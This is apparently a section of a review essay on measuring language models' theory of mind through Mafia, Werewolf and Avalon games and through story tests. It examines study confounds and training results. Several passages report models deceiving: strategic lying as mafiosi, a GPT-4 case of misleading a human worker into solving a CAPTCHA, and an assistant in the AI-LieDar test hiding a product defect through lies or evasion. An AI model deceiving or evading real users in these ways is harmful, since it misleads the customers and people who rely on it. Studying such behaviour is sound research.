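None of these scores shows how well people would do. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared models with people by asking an outside reader, instead of the players, who the mafiosi were. They ran 35 Mafia games among ten copies of GPT-4o, two of them mafiosi, and took 28 text-message games between people from an existing collection. GPT-4-Turbo read each game's daytime conversation and votes, with the roles removed, and named two suspects.

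| Result | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mafioso correct | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| At least one correct by random choice | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Both mafiosi correct | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Both correct by random choice | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The reader found the mafiosi less often in the games among models, and Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deceives better than people do. The evidence for this is weak. The human games had slightly fewer players on average, which accounts for 2.5 points of the 6.3-point difference in the first row. Each game also contributes several guesses to the percentages, because the reader guessed again after each day, using the conversation so far. Even if all 198 guesses had come from separate games, a difference of this size could easily be chance. After the fourth day, the reader did better on the games among models, naming at least one mafioso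 in 78% of the nine that remained, compared with 62.5% of the eight remaining human games.

The two sets of conversations also differ greatly in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged six. The model games also had almost four times as many messages, so each contained around 29,500 words, compared with about 430 in a human game. The reader therefore had nearly 70 times as much text to search in the model games, which might have given it more clues or made the useful ones harder to find. A mafioso who can reply in a few words also has a different task from one who has to write a paragraph without sounding evasive.

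The innocent players' behavior can also lower the detection rate. The reader has to find a difference between mafiosi and villagers, and in the model games all ten players were copies of GPT-4o with much the same style. If the villagers hedged and shifted blame as often as the mafiosi did, the mafiosi would be hard to find even if they did nothing clever. In one game, the reader accused an innocent player, Elliot, partly because he kept pointing to the same two suspects.

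The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. A better version would put people and a current model in the same games, limit everyone to short messages, and ask the players themselves whom they suspect before and after each discussion. Human and model mafiosi would then face the same listeners.

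## Reasons for good or bad play other than theory of mind

A mafioso may avoid being voted out because it took the villagers' beliefs into account, or because a villager who saw through its lie typed the vote in the wrong format. Confounds already mentioned include judges' preference for long speeches, the small advantages of being named Bob and of speaking last, and the ready-made alibis in AmongUs-X. Others can change a win rate by tens of percentage points, and some make a player look worse at understanding people than it is.

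### When suspicious behavior has only one explanation

In ordinary Werewolf, hesitation, contradictions and weak excuses suggest that a player is a werewolf. A villager can do well by voting for whoever looks most suspicious, without considering why anyone might want to look that way. To make this shortcut fail, *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins only by being voted out, in which case everyone else loses. The other players are two werewolves, a doctor and six villagers, with no seer.

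Suppose the werewolves kill an innocent player on the first night, which leaves nine. Assume that a werewolf or the Jester looks suspicious with probability 0.8 and an innocent player with probability 0.2. Ben looks suspicious. Fay, a villager, knows that the other eight players are two werewolves, the Jester and five innocents. Ann is a werewolf and knows that Ben isn't her partner, so to her he is either the Jester or one of six innocents. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

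| Ben's role | Fay's estimate | Ann's estimate | If the group votes Ben out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 47% | 0% | The villagers benefit |
| Jester | 24% | 40% | The Jester wins and everyone else loses |
| Innocent | 29% | 60% | The werewolves benefit |

Voting for Ben is a reasonable gamble for Fay but a bad one for Ann. Ann would benefit as much if any other innocent player were eliminated, and a player who looks innocent has only a 4% chance of being the Jester. She can also kill Ben at night without any risk of losing to him.

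Mittal ran 60 games, ten in each of six conditions. One model played every role, and in half the games the Jester could read notes from earlier games.

| Model | Jester's wins without notes | Jester's wins with notes | Games in which a werewolf voted for the Jester on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 60% | 60–70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 70% | 20–30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 60% | 30–50% |

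The Jester won 60–70% of the games in four conditions and 55% overall. The werewolves won at most 20% in any condition. But GPT-4.1's werewolves lost all 11 games that Mittal ran without a Jester, so the Jester can't be the only reason they did badly.

The werewolves' votes are more informative. If they voted at random among the non-werewolves, at least one would vote for the Jester in 14% of games if they chose together and 27% if they chose separately. DeepSeek's werewolves were close to these rates, while GPT-4.1's picked the Jester far more often. Mittal had warned them in the prompt not to vote for someone who seemed "too suspicious", so they had the rule but didn't apply it. The result wasn't due to a particular name either. When Mittal shuffled the roles among the names and reran GPT-4.1, a werewolf voted for the Jester in 93% of the 30 games with notes.

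The villagers' results are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1's villagers won every game without a Jester but only 35% of games with one. Mittal takes the difference as a measure of missing theory of mind, but the Jester makes the game harder for any villager. In the example, Fay updates perfectly and still can't rule out that Ben is the Jester. When Mittal had a model read the public transcripts, it recognized the Jester only 25% of the time, and Mittal concluded that nothing in the transcripts distinguishes the Jester from a werewolf. If so, even a villager with perfect theory of mind couldn't have told them apart.

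With ten games per condition, a result of 70% is compatible with a true rate from 40% to 89%. GPT-4.1 did 10 points worse with the notes in the original games but 31 points better with them in the rerun. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Much newer models play related games far better, so Mittal's figures may not hold for them.

### Recognizing a player by their wording

*InMind* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested for another shortcut using 30 games of Avalon played by people. One experienced player explained their reasoning during each game. A model first described this player's way of reasoning from games the player had only watched, then had to identify the player among six anonymous ones in a new game.

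The 11 models picked the right player 10–24% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. A simple program that matched players' wording to the experienced player's notes was right 16% of the time. The models agreed with the program in 14–29% of cases, and Li and colleagues conclude that most of the models relied on wording. The agreement is weak evidence for that, since two random guessers would agree 17% of the time.

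Clearer evidence comes from another of their tasks, in which the models had to fill in the missing names in comments that the player wrote after the game, such as a remark that someone had never voiced any doubt. The models did well when they could read the player's notes from each round, but much worse without them. Three human experts were accurate with or without the notes. The models, now outdated, seem to have needed text that already linked each name to an event, whereas the experts could work out the link from the game.

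Researchers who score the wording of lies face a similar problem. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf dialogue that models wrote in Chinese, notes that research on human deception suggests what to measure but doesn't show that those measures are valid for models.

An experimenter could test whether a player depends on wording by rewriting everyone's statements in the same plain style without changing the claims or votes. A player that relies on the evidence should do about as well as before.

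### Tactics that others worked out

A language model's training data may include advice on how to play Mafia, and its developer may give the model more. In Avalon, some human players on the evil side let the first quests succeed and sabotage later ones, a tactic they call the "sleeper agent". In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1 played Avalon with different amounts of reasoning. Evil players used the tactic in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort. With low effort, they used it in none of 6 games in the same experiment and in 27 of 76 other games.

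The extra reasoning may have helped the model work out that early successes would earn trust, or it may have helped the model remember and carry out a well-known tactic. An experimenter could test which by having the software choose the quest teams at random. Trust would no longer help a player get onto a team, so an evil player who understands the purpose of waiting to sabotage quests should mostly stop waiting.

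Instructions can also make a model's reasoning look deeper than it is. Mittal used keywords to sort the Jester's notes by how many points of view they considered. Notes in the top category contrasted two impressions, such as looking like a werewolf without looking like a villager. About 15% of DeepSeek's notes were in this category, compared with 5% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's. But the Jester's prompt already included the instruction to seem like a werewolf and not like a Jester, so a model could produce such a contrast by adapting its instructions. When two language models re-sorted the notes, they agreed with the keyword method on individual notes no better than chance, although they ranked the three players' models in the same order.

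### How much of the skill is in the harness?

The Mindgames Arena competition, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, let entrants build any harness they liked. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the organizers' and participants' report, covers 944 agents from 76 teams. One of the competition's four games was Secret Mafia, with two mafiosi, a doctor, a detective and two villagers. Several teams measured how much their additions helped.

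| Model | First version | Final version | What the team added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 15% | 70% | Strategic advice, then separate steps for assessing the players and choosing an action |
| GPT-5 nano | 52% | 78% | A tidier game record, explicit beliefs and plans, and lessons from self-play |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 45% | A better prompt, a memory with guesses about roles, and training on a stronger model's games |

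Each team ran its own tests, so the rows can't be compared. But the first two teams didn't change the model, and one of them more than quadrupled its win rate.

Most of the gain was in the village roles. GPT-5 nano's win rate rose from 16% to 60% as a villager, while as a mafioso it stayed between 88% and 96%. *MINDGAMES* infers that models find the informed roles easier. The rules explain much of this, however. If nobody uses the doctor or detective and the village votes at random, it has to hit a mafioso among five players and then the other among three. Its chance of winning is

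$$\frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{3}=\frac{2}{15}\approx 13\%$$

The mafia therefore wins about 87% of such games without deceiving anyone. GPT-5 nano's villagers started close to the chance rate, and the harness raised their win rate well above it. The high win rate of its mafiosi is almost no evidence of how well they lied.

Revac, described in *Revac* (Arya, Anish and Ranjan, 2026), won the unrestricted division of the Secret Mafia track. It won 83% of its 52 games, and the runner-up won 82% of 50. One part of Revac analyzes the game, and another decides what to say or how to vote. A memory module keeps a profile of each player and a graph of who has accused, defended or voted against whom. A final module selects a tone, such as aggressive or withdrawn.

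In one game, two players claimed to be the detective and accused each other. Two more claimed to be the doctor. One said he had protected one of the supposed detectives, and the other said he had saved himself. Revac noted that the first doctor's claim helped that detective, and that the second doctor's claim explained why nobody had died. It correctly concluded that the first supposed doctor and the detective he said he had protected were the mafiosi.

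Arya and colleagues also tested three versions of the harness with three models on 13 difficult situations. The table shows the share of roles that each combination identified correctly.

| Version | Main addition | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5, low effort | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revac | Analysis before acting | 62% | 74% | 78% |
| Revac2_1 | Profiles and graph | 74% | 78% | 82% |
| Revac_8 | Choice of tone | 89% | 78% | 80% |

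The harness helped GPT-5 mini a lot but made little difference to the other two models. Even that gain is uncertain. Arya and colleagues acknowledge that thirteen cases are few. More than half of the gain also came with the last version, whose main addition affects how Revac speaks, and it isn't obvious why that would help identify anyone's role.

Some kinds of help compromise a theory-of-mind test more than others. A record of who voted for whom saves the model from having to remember the votes, as a notepad would for a person. But Arya and colleagues, who developed Revac, also decided that accusations and defenses were what mattered, and that two players who keep defending each other may be partners. The model then has less need to work out why a mafioso would protect someone. They say that they chose these features by hand for Mafia and would like future agents to find the relevant ones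 themselves.

Testing several models with and without the full harness, as Revac's developers partly did, helps show how much of the skill comes from the model and how much from the harness. Even a bare harness should give the model the rules and an accurate record of events, so that it doesn't fail for lack of basic information.

### Invalid moves and forgotten deaths

Players can also do worse than their understanding of others would allow. In Secret Mafia, a villager who has correctly identified a mafioso is still out of the game after two invalid votes in a row. In the final stage of the competition, 444 of the 882 Secret Mafia games contained at least one error. Most were invalid moves, and 45 were attempts by the doctor to protect someone who was already dead.

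These errors hurt the players who made them and helped their opponents. The top agent in the small-model division made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, while other players made errors in 129 of them and forfeited in 61. The games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, so many ended before there was much to infer from anyone's behavior. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the Secret Mafia rankings mostly reflect how well an agent survived other agents' failures.

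The organizers recommend reporting error-free games separately, but this wouldn't have helped much here, since the best small models had one error-free game each. The organizers have also released a fixed set of opponents that make few errors, and a new agent can play 96 games of Secret Mafia against them. It would be simpler for the software to list the legal votes and let the player choose one. Unlike a menu of alibis, such a list doesn't suggest a strategy.

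Giving a model a memory doesn't always make up for what it forgets. In one study, Qwen3-8B won 25% of its games with an improved prompt, but only 17% after the researchers added a memory with guesses about everyone's role. Its win rate rose to 45% after they trained it on games by a stronger model. In another study, Qwen3-8B decided what to remember and also did worse than without a memory. A model can make mistakes when it writes its own summary, so an accurate list of deaths and votes from the game software is a better control. Ackerman's models improved greatly when they got a list of what each player knew, but such a list would give away too much in a test of whether models can work this out.

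Some of that second team's early agents revealed that they were in the mafia because their private reasoning ended up in their public statements. The model may not have known which part of its output was public, so these leaks don't necessarily show that it failed to consider what the others would read. The team solved the problem by having the model mark its private reasoning, so that the software could publish only the rest.

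### Reluctance to lie

Companies train chat models to be honest, but a mafioso has to mislead people. A model might know exactly which lie would work and still not tell it. Suppose model A wins 80% of its games as a mafioso when it lies and 50% when it gives evasive answers, but lies in only one game out of five. Its win rate is

$$0.2\times 80\%+0.8\times 50\%=56\%$$

Model B lies in every game and wins 60%. B has the higher win rate, although A is better at lying.

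There is some evidence of such reluctance. *MINDGAMES* reports that several teams found their models unwilling to lie outright as mafiosi and attributes this to training on human feedback, but it gives no figures. Milkowski and Weninger's impostors also tended to give vague answers rather than outright lies. Mittal's models had to label each statement they made by type of deception. GPT-4.1 never labelled its own statements as made-up information, while DeepSeek-V3.1, playing the Jester, used that label about 62% of the time.

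Other results suggest that models are willing to deceive people in a game. Mittal's werewolves labelled 91–100% of their own statements as deceptive, but the label also covered omissions and agreeing with others to blend in, so not all of these statements were necessarily lies. Revac lied outright when playing a mafioso: "I'm just a normal villager guys, no special powers." The GPT-4o mafiosi of Kao and colleagues were no easier to catch than human ones in the games as a whole. *WOLF* (2025), which describes the software that Mittal adapted, says that models can deceive convincingly even after training to be honest. One of its examples is GPT-4 pretending to have impaired vision so that a human worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block programs.

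Models therefore do deceive in games, but some seem to avoid inventing facts. None of these studies shows that honesty training explains this avoidance. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after that training.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) offers a way to measure willingness to lie on its own. It adapts Secret Hitler, a game in which a minority of fascists hides among liberals. The model receives the record of a game in which it is the fascist leader and the other players demand to know which side it is on. It will probably lose if it tells the truth, but may win if it lies. The study found that models lied strategically. The game has an unenforced law against lying, so a model that confesses may be following the game's rules rather than its training.

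Researchers could also give the model several possible lies and ask it privately which one the other players would believe. A model that refuses to lie in public could then still show that it understands its listeners. Researchers can also use games that don't require lying. In Moore and colleagues' MindGames task, the persuader could only tell the truth, so a reluctance to lie can't explain why o3 failed to ask what its target wanted.

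### Reputations from earlier games

People who play together often remember how their friends behave when hiding something. Ellawela gave five copies of GPT-5.1 a similar memory across 50 games of Avalon. After each game, the players learned everyone's role and wrote comments on their own play and on the other players. They could read some of these comments in later games.

The players soon began to mention earlier games. In the third game, Bob suggested Alice and Diana for the first quest because both tended to play "pretty straightforwardly early". By game 20, Alice and Diana had received the most positive comments, and Bob and Eve the fewest. In the next 30 games, Alice and Diana got 150 places on quest teams, 46% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve got. Excluding the times that leaders chose themselves, the difference was 38%.

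All five players were the same model, so Alice's good reputation can't have come from a more trustworthy character. She may have been on the good side more often in the early games. The other players called her "straightforward" 28 times when she had been good and only once when she had been evil, and they wrote these comments after learning her role. Her name may also have helped, since the players kept the same names throughout. If leaders also preferred Alice in games without memory, her reputation wouldn't explain the whole difference.

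The roles are random in every game, so to an ordinary good player, each of the other four has a 50% chance of being evil, whatever they were last time. A player who trusts Alice because she was good in an earlier game is making a mistake, and Bob eventually warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". Remembering how someone behaves when evil can be useful, but a player who does this may be recognizing a habit rather than working out what the other person wants now.

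Ellawela also ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, with five to ten players. The evil side won 40 games with memory and 48 without. Memory may have helped the good side, but a difference of this size could easily be chance. The players' memories also included advice to themselves, so any benefit might have come from better general play rather than from knowing other players' reputations. Giving everyone a new name in each game, while letting them keep their advice, would help separate these explanations by removing only the reputations.

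### Controls for each confound

| Confound | Effect on the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious behavior points to only one side | Too high for villagers who follow suspicion | Add a role that benefits from looking suspicious |
| Wording gives players away | Too high | Rewrite all statements in one plain style |
| The model remembers a tactic from human play | Too high under familiar rules | Change a rule so that the tactic no longer makes sense |
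| The developer supplies strategy | Usually too high | Test several models with a bare and a full harness |
| Players make invalid moves | Too low for those who make them, too high for their opponents | List the legal moves and report error-free games separately |
| The model forgets events | Too low | Supply an accurate record of deaths and votes |
| The model avoids lying | Too low for mafiosi, too high for the villagers who face them | Ask privately which lie would work, or use games that don't require lying |
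| Players remember earlier games | Too high or too low | Change the names in every game but let players keep general lessons |

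## Whether skill in the games carries over to other social tasks

Controls rule out one explanation at a time, but researchers can also test whether skill in a game carries over to other tasks. If models win at Mafia because they are generally good at reasoning about other minds, those that play well should also do well on other theory-of-mind tests, and training a model on one game should help it in games with different rules that require the same ability.

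Game scores and story-test scores may rise together because strong models are good at most things. Training on the games can also improve other social tasks by teaching habits unrelated to reasoning about what others think. Neither result would therefore settle whether theory of mind carries over from the games. But a model that improves only at the games it trained on has probably learned to play those games rather than a general social skill.

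### Training on three games, testing on three others

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used six games from a collection of 22 that He, Zhou and Sap (2026) introduced in *SocialGym*.

| Game | Used for | Hidden side |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | Training | Two werewolves |
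| Undercover | Training | Two players whose secret word differs slightly from everyone else's |
| Insider | Training | One player who already knows the word the others are trying to guess |
| Spyfall | Testing | One player who doesn't know the location the others share |
| Resistance | Testing | Two spies who can sabotage missions |
| Chameleon | Testing | One player who doesn't know the word the others hint at |

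The model first learned to imitate turns by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B from games those models had won. It then learned from its own wins and losses:

1. The program deals the roles. The model takes one seat, fixed copies of the imitation-trained version play its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B plays the other team.
2. They play the same deal eight times. The games differ because the models choose their words partly at random.
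3. The program compares the reward for each game, $r_i$, with the average of the eight, $\bar r$, and divides by their standard deviation, $s$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

4. Training makes everything the model did in a game more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative.

If the model wins two of the eight games, each win gets 1.73 and each loss gets −0.58. Every turn in a game gets the same value, so training also reinforces a blunder if the team wins anyway. The reward does not depend on what the model believed about the other players.

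The table shows how often each version beat Gemma-3-27B.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Three trained games | Three other games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with strategic advice | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After learning from wins and losses | 81.1% | 54.4% |

GPT-5 wrote the advice after reading records of the untrained model's games. The advice added about 6 points on average. Imitation helped only in the trained games, so the last stage must account for nearly all the improvement in the other games.

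The 54.4% is optimistic, however, because He and colleagues report the result from the stage of training that did best on those same three games. With further training, the model's win rate rose to 85.6% in the trained games and fell to 44.7% in the others. A second run from the start reached 51.4% in the other games but later dropped to 38.1%, slightly below the imitation stage. Ten more runs, with half as many games per step, ended at an average of 45.8%. A gain of about 6 points over imitation is therefore a better estimate than 15.

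### Finding werewolves carries over better than hiding them

He et al. also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played against in training. On the majority side, its win rate over all six games was about 16 points higher than after the imitation stage, the same gain as against Gemma. On the hidden side, its win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen. The model had apparently learned what worked on Gemma. If it had been working out what its particular listeners believed, its success should have depended less on who they were.

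The majority's skill carried over, but it may not have required much insight into other players. In one game of Werewolves, Michelle, the Seer, said that Donald was innocent and that Kathleen and Laura looked suspicious because they were pushing to target Shirley. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated most of her speech word for word, and Shirley referred to herself by name. All four voted for Kathleen, who was a werewolf, and the village won. At this stage, 43% of the model's speeches nearly copied an earlier one, compared with 19% after imitation.

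Four villagers can do very well against two werewolves by copying an honest Seer and voting as a block, and this doesn't require them to think about what anyone believes. An experimenter could test whether villagers are only copying by having a werewolf claim to be the Seer first, because villagers who only copy would follow the werewolf.

The benefit was also limited to similar games. When He and colleagues rated the models on 17 competitive games, Qwen3-4B scored 42 Elo points higher than it had after the imitation stage, because it improved at the hidden-role games. It did not improve significantly at bluffing games, games about alliances, or simple strategic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

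One habit spread beyond the games. In a test called AI-LieDar, the model plays an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product it is selling. The table shows how the model responded.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Evasive or partly true | Outright lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After the longest training on wins | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

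Training on wins replaced many of the lies with evasions but didn't make the model more honest. It had changed in a similar way in the games, where it told fewer outright falsehoods but more often accused players it knew to be innocent, which is hard to disprove. The training did affect the model's social behavior by making it prefer safe ways of misleading people, but the model could have this preference without understanding any better what a customer believes.

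### Reading others and influencing them

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, from October 2026, reports less success when the model was rewarded only for winning. In Werewolf, the model won about 88% of its games at the best point in training but only 38% at the end. The model from He and colleagues may have done better because it first learned to imitate good players.

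The October study then splits the skill into social reading, which means working out hidden roles from what players say and do, and social influence, which means changing how other players vote. It rewards each directly.

In the reading test, the model named the players it thought were werewolves, and the program scored the list against the true roles. Qwen2.5-7B improved from about 0.46 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a separate analysis by day, its score after one day of discussion rose from 0.42 to 0.53, and its score after three days rose from 0.34 to 0.75, so the model had become much better at combining evidence as it accumulated. That skill is useful, but GRAIL also combined evidence, using a graph that didn't represent anyone's beliefs.

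The researchers studied influence using votes on proposed teams in Avalon. The other players voted once, read a message from the model, and voted again, which isolated the message's effect. The model earned a reward when the second vote went in its favor. Over training, favorable second votes became 11 to 21 percentage points more common, depending on the model. In One Night Werewolf, where the model had to draw votes away from a hidden werewolf, the gains varied more, from 2 to 29 points.

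The researchers acknowledge they don't know why the messages worked. A message may have given the listeners evidence they lacked, or it may have worked through repetition, a confident tone or a quirk of the listening model. Only the first would require the speaker to consider what the listeners know.

Persuasion can also do harm when a player misjudges the others, since a persuasive villager who suspects the wrong player helps the group make a mistake. Prompting Qwen3-4B's villagers to plan how to influence the others lowered their win rate from 21% to 12%. When the prompt also asked them to keep track of their suspicions, the win rate rose to 34%.

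In the last experiment, the team rewarded both abilities together and trained all the villagers at once. In nine-player Werewolf, these villagers won between 72% and 96% of their games against nine models, so they had learned more than how to beat one opponent. Ratings of their reasoning about roles also rose from 1.35 to 2.25 out of 5 after training. The paper describes the raters as people but also refers to Qwen3.7-Plus as an evaluator, so it is unclear how many of the ratings came from people.

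All of these tests use social-deduction games. The researchers don't report whether the training helped with any other social task, and they say that success against other models doesn't show that a model would succeed with people.

### What else the training could pass on

A model that learns to play Werewolf also learns to make valid moves, stay on topic and speak in a way that suits its role. These skills would help in almost any game. He and colleagues' untrained model lacked some of them. As a citizen in Chameleon, it named the secret word in 90% of its speeches, which gave the hidden player the answer.

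Basic competence can't easily explain the whole gain, though. Imitation reduced that figure to 28% and cut incoherent speech from 17% to 5%, but the win rate in the three other games barely changed. It rose only in the later stage, when the share of the majority's votes that went to hidden players also rose from 47% to 64%. Better coordination or better use of evidence is a more likely cause, and either could improve without better modelling of minds.

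Researchers could train a second copy of the model, as a control, on games with the same turns, votes and messages but no secrets. They could then test both copies on a task such as Decrypto, where a good hint depends on what each listener knows. Any improvement that both copies shared couldn't come from learning to reason about hidden knowledge. Neither training study reports such a comparison.

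Written lessons seem to carry over even less well than training. He, Zhou and Sap had GPT-5-mini play against itself and write a strategy guide. A guide to the game being played raised its rating by 51 points on average, mostly because of gains in Werewolves. A guide drawn from the other games lowered its rating by 13 points, which could be due to chance. Training on stories may carry over just as poorly. He, Zhou and Sap cite a 2026 experiment by Sarangi and Salam in which small models improved at false-belief questions but failed when the structure of the task changed.

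### Following who heard what

Tests based on stories and conversations offer a separate measure of theory of mind. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, used conversations that people leave and rejoin. In one, Kailey goes for coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model reads everything and then answers several kinds of question:

- What breed does Kailey think the dog is?
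- Who could correctly say what breed it is?
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever?

Some questions ask for a list of names and others ask about each person in turn, but all of them depend on the fact that Kailey was out of the room. The strict measure therefore gives a model credit only if it answers every question about that piece of information correctly, not counting one that requires a free-form answer. A model that picks the right belief from two options but then lists Kailey among those who know the breed gets no credit.

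In 2023, GPT-4 scored 12.3 out of 100 on this measure. In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. The rerun used a fifth of the question sets and a language model as grader, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but such a large increase must be mostly real.

The human score was 87.5, but people had an easier test. Kim and colleagues didn't ask them the yes-or-no questions, because these repeat what the lists already cover. People had to get three kinds of question right, while models had to get five. Someone who answers each kind correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass 86% of sets with three kinds and 77% of sets with five. Errors on such similar questions tend to occur together, so the real effect is probably smaller. The human score also comes from only 32 sets, answered by graduate students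 in computer science, and is compatible with a true rate from about 72% to 95%.

Some of the test's answers are also doubtful. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, Nina arrives, and Collin greets Nina as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina hasn't heard about the tradition. But if he has mistaken her for Elena, he would think she has heard about it. A model that gave this sensible answer failed the whole set.

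Other errors were clearly the model's own. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew about a volunteering trip that another speaker had described before he joined the conversation. The model had read the whole conversation and treated information it had as information Nathaniel had too, much as models did when predicting Eve's guesses in Decrypto.

A high score wouldn't necessarily show a general ability either. Kim and colleagues trained Flan-T5-XL, a small model, on part of the test, and it scored 53.7 on conversations about new topics, far above GPT-4's score. It may have learned to answer this type of question rather than gained a general ability to keep track of what people know.

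De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, studied why reasoning models do better on theory-of-mind tests. They used classic stories and new variants of the small changes that had made GPT-3 fail. Reasoning models were less affected by changes in wording and detail. They think these models find the right answer more reliably, rather than having a new way of reasoning about minds.

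### From a belief to an action

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested what models do with a character's belief once they have identified it. In one of its 1,147 stories, Mary picks up a can of Pringles that contains moldy chips and walks to the supermarket cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable.

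In an updated version of the test, GPT-5, from 2025, was right 98.5% of the time about what the character knew, 64.4% about what the character would do, and 40.0% about whether the action was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each. GPT-5 usually recognized that characters like Mary didn't know about problems like the mold, but more often than not it judged them unreasonable for acting on what they knew.

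The question about reasonableness is slightly ambiguous, since buying moldy chips is a bad idea whether or not Mary knows about the mold. But models could often give the intended answer after a reminder. When the prompt included Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about what the character knew, its score for judging the action rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o improved much less, from 15.3% to 42.2%. Claude could evidently use the character's belief to judge the action, but often didn't do so without the reminder.

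SimpleToM still asks only about other people's conduct, so in Riemer and colleagues' terms even its harder questions mostly test literal theory of mind.

MOSAIC, a test from August 2026, requires the model to act. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) placed two characters in a virtual room with two boxes, one containing a reward. One character knows which box has the reward and has to either guide the other to it or mislead it. The characters can move, look, change their facial expressions and, every third round, speak.

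The prompt also specifies whether the informed character may think about the other character's beliefs. In the competitive version, an informed character that doesn't consider those beliefs should walk straight to the reward and reveal its location, while one that does should get the other character to look in the wrong box.

Yan and colleagues tested 11 models that process images as well as text, with 200 trials each. Instructions to consider the other character's beliefs didn't reliably change the models' behavior in the expected way. Most models gave no consistent signals with their movements or gaze. One model moved and looked towards the reward in the cooperative games, but the other character didn't follow.

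These failures could have causes other than poor theory of mind. Some models hardly moved, and others kept choosing the box on the same side. A model that can't find its way around a room will fail however well it understands its partner. The models were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and no people took the test. MOSAIC suggests that telling a model to consider beliefs doesn't guarantee that it will act suitably, but it provides little evidence about the best current models.

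### Game ratings and test scores across models

*SocialGym* appears to contain the only published comparison of social-deduction ratings with theory-of-mind tests across a range of models. He, Zhou and Sap ranked ten models by their ratings in the six hidden-role games and correlated this ranking with the models' rankings on other tests. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with hidden-role rating |
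|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | Theory of mind in stories | 0.90 |
| FANToM | Theory of mind in conversations | 0.87 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge and reasoning | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions | 0.76 |

Models that played the games well also did well on the theory-of-mind tests, as we would expect if they had a general ability to model minds. But they did almost as well on science questions. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, and almost any two difficult tests will rank such different models in a similar order.

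A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores agree after allowing for a third. If G is the game rating, T the ToMBench score and M the MMLU-Pro score, it is

$$r_{GT\cdot M}=\frac{r_{GT}-r_{GM}\,r_{TM}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GM}^2)(1-r_{TM}^2)}}$$

Game scores correlate with ToMBench at $r_{GT}=0.90$ and with MMLU-Pro at $r_{GM}=0.81$. The partial correlation between game scores and ToMBench, controlling for MMLU-Pro, is therefore at least 0.67, whatever the correlation between ToMBench and MMLU-Pro. This suggests that the games and ToMBench both measure something that MMLU-Pro doesn't. But with only ten models, the true partial correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.9. The games and ToMBench might also share a demand for following a long text rather than for understanding minds.

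The contrast was clearer when He, Zhou and Sap counted only how often the informed players in Chameleon and Spyfall kept the secret out of their clues or public discussion. This correlated with FANToM at 0.85 and 0.91, but with the two general tests at only 0.34 to 0.51. To keep a secret, a player has to remember that someone in the group doesn't know it, which is also what FANToM tests.

GPT-5-mini, one of the best players, never gave the secret word as its clue in Chameleon, but it named the word in the later discussion in 70% of its games. In one game, its citizens gave rugby terms as clues, and then one of them explained that all the clues pointed to rugby. The prompt included no warning that the Chameleon could read the citizens' messages, although the rules listed the Chameleon among the players in the discussion.

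A stricter test would compare many models of similar general ability and check whether the better players also adapt better when only a listener's knowledge changes.
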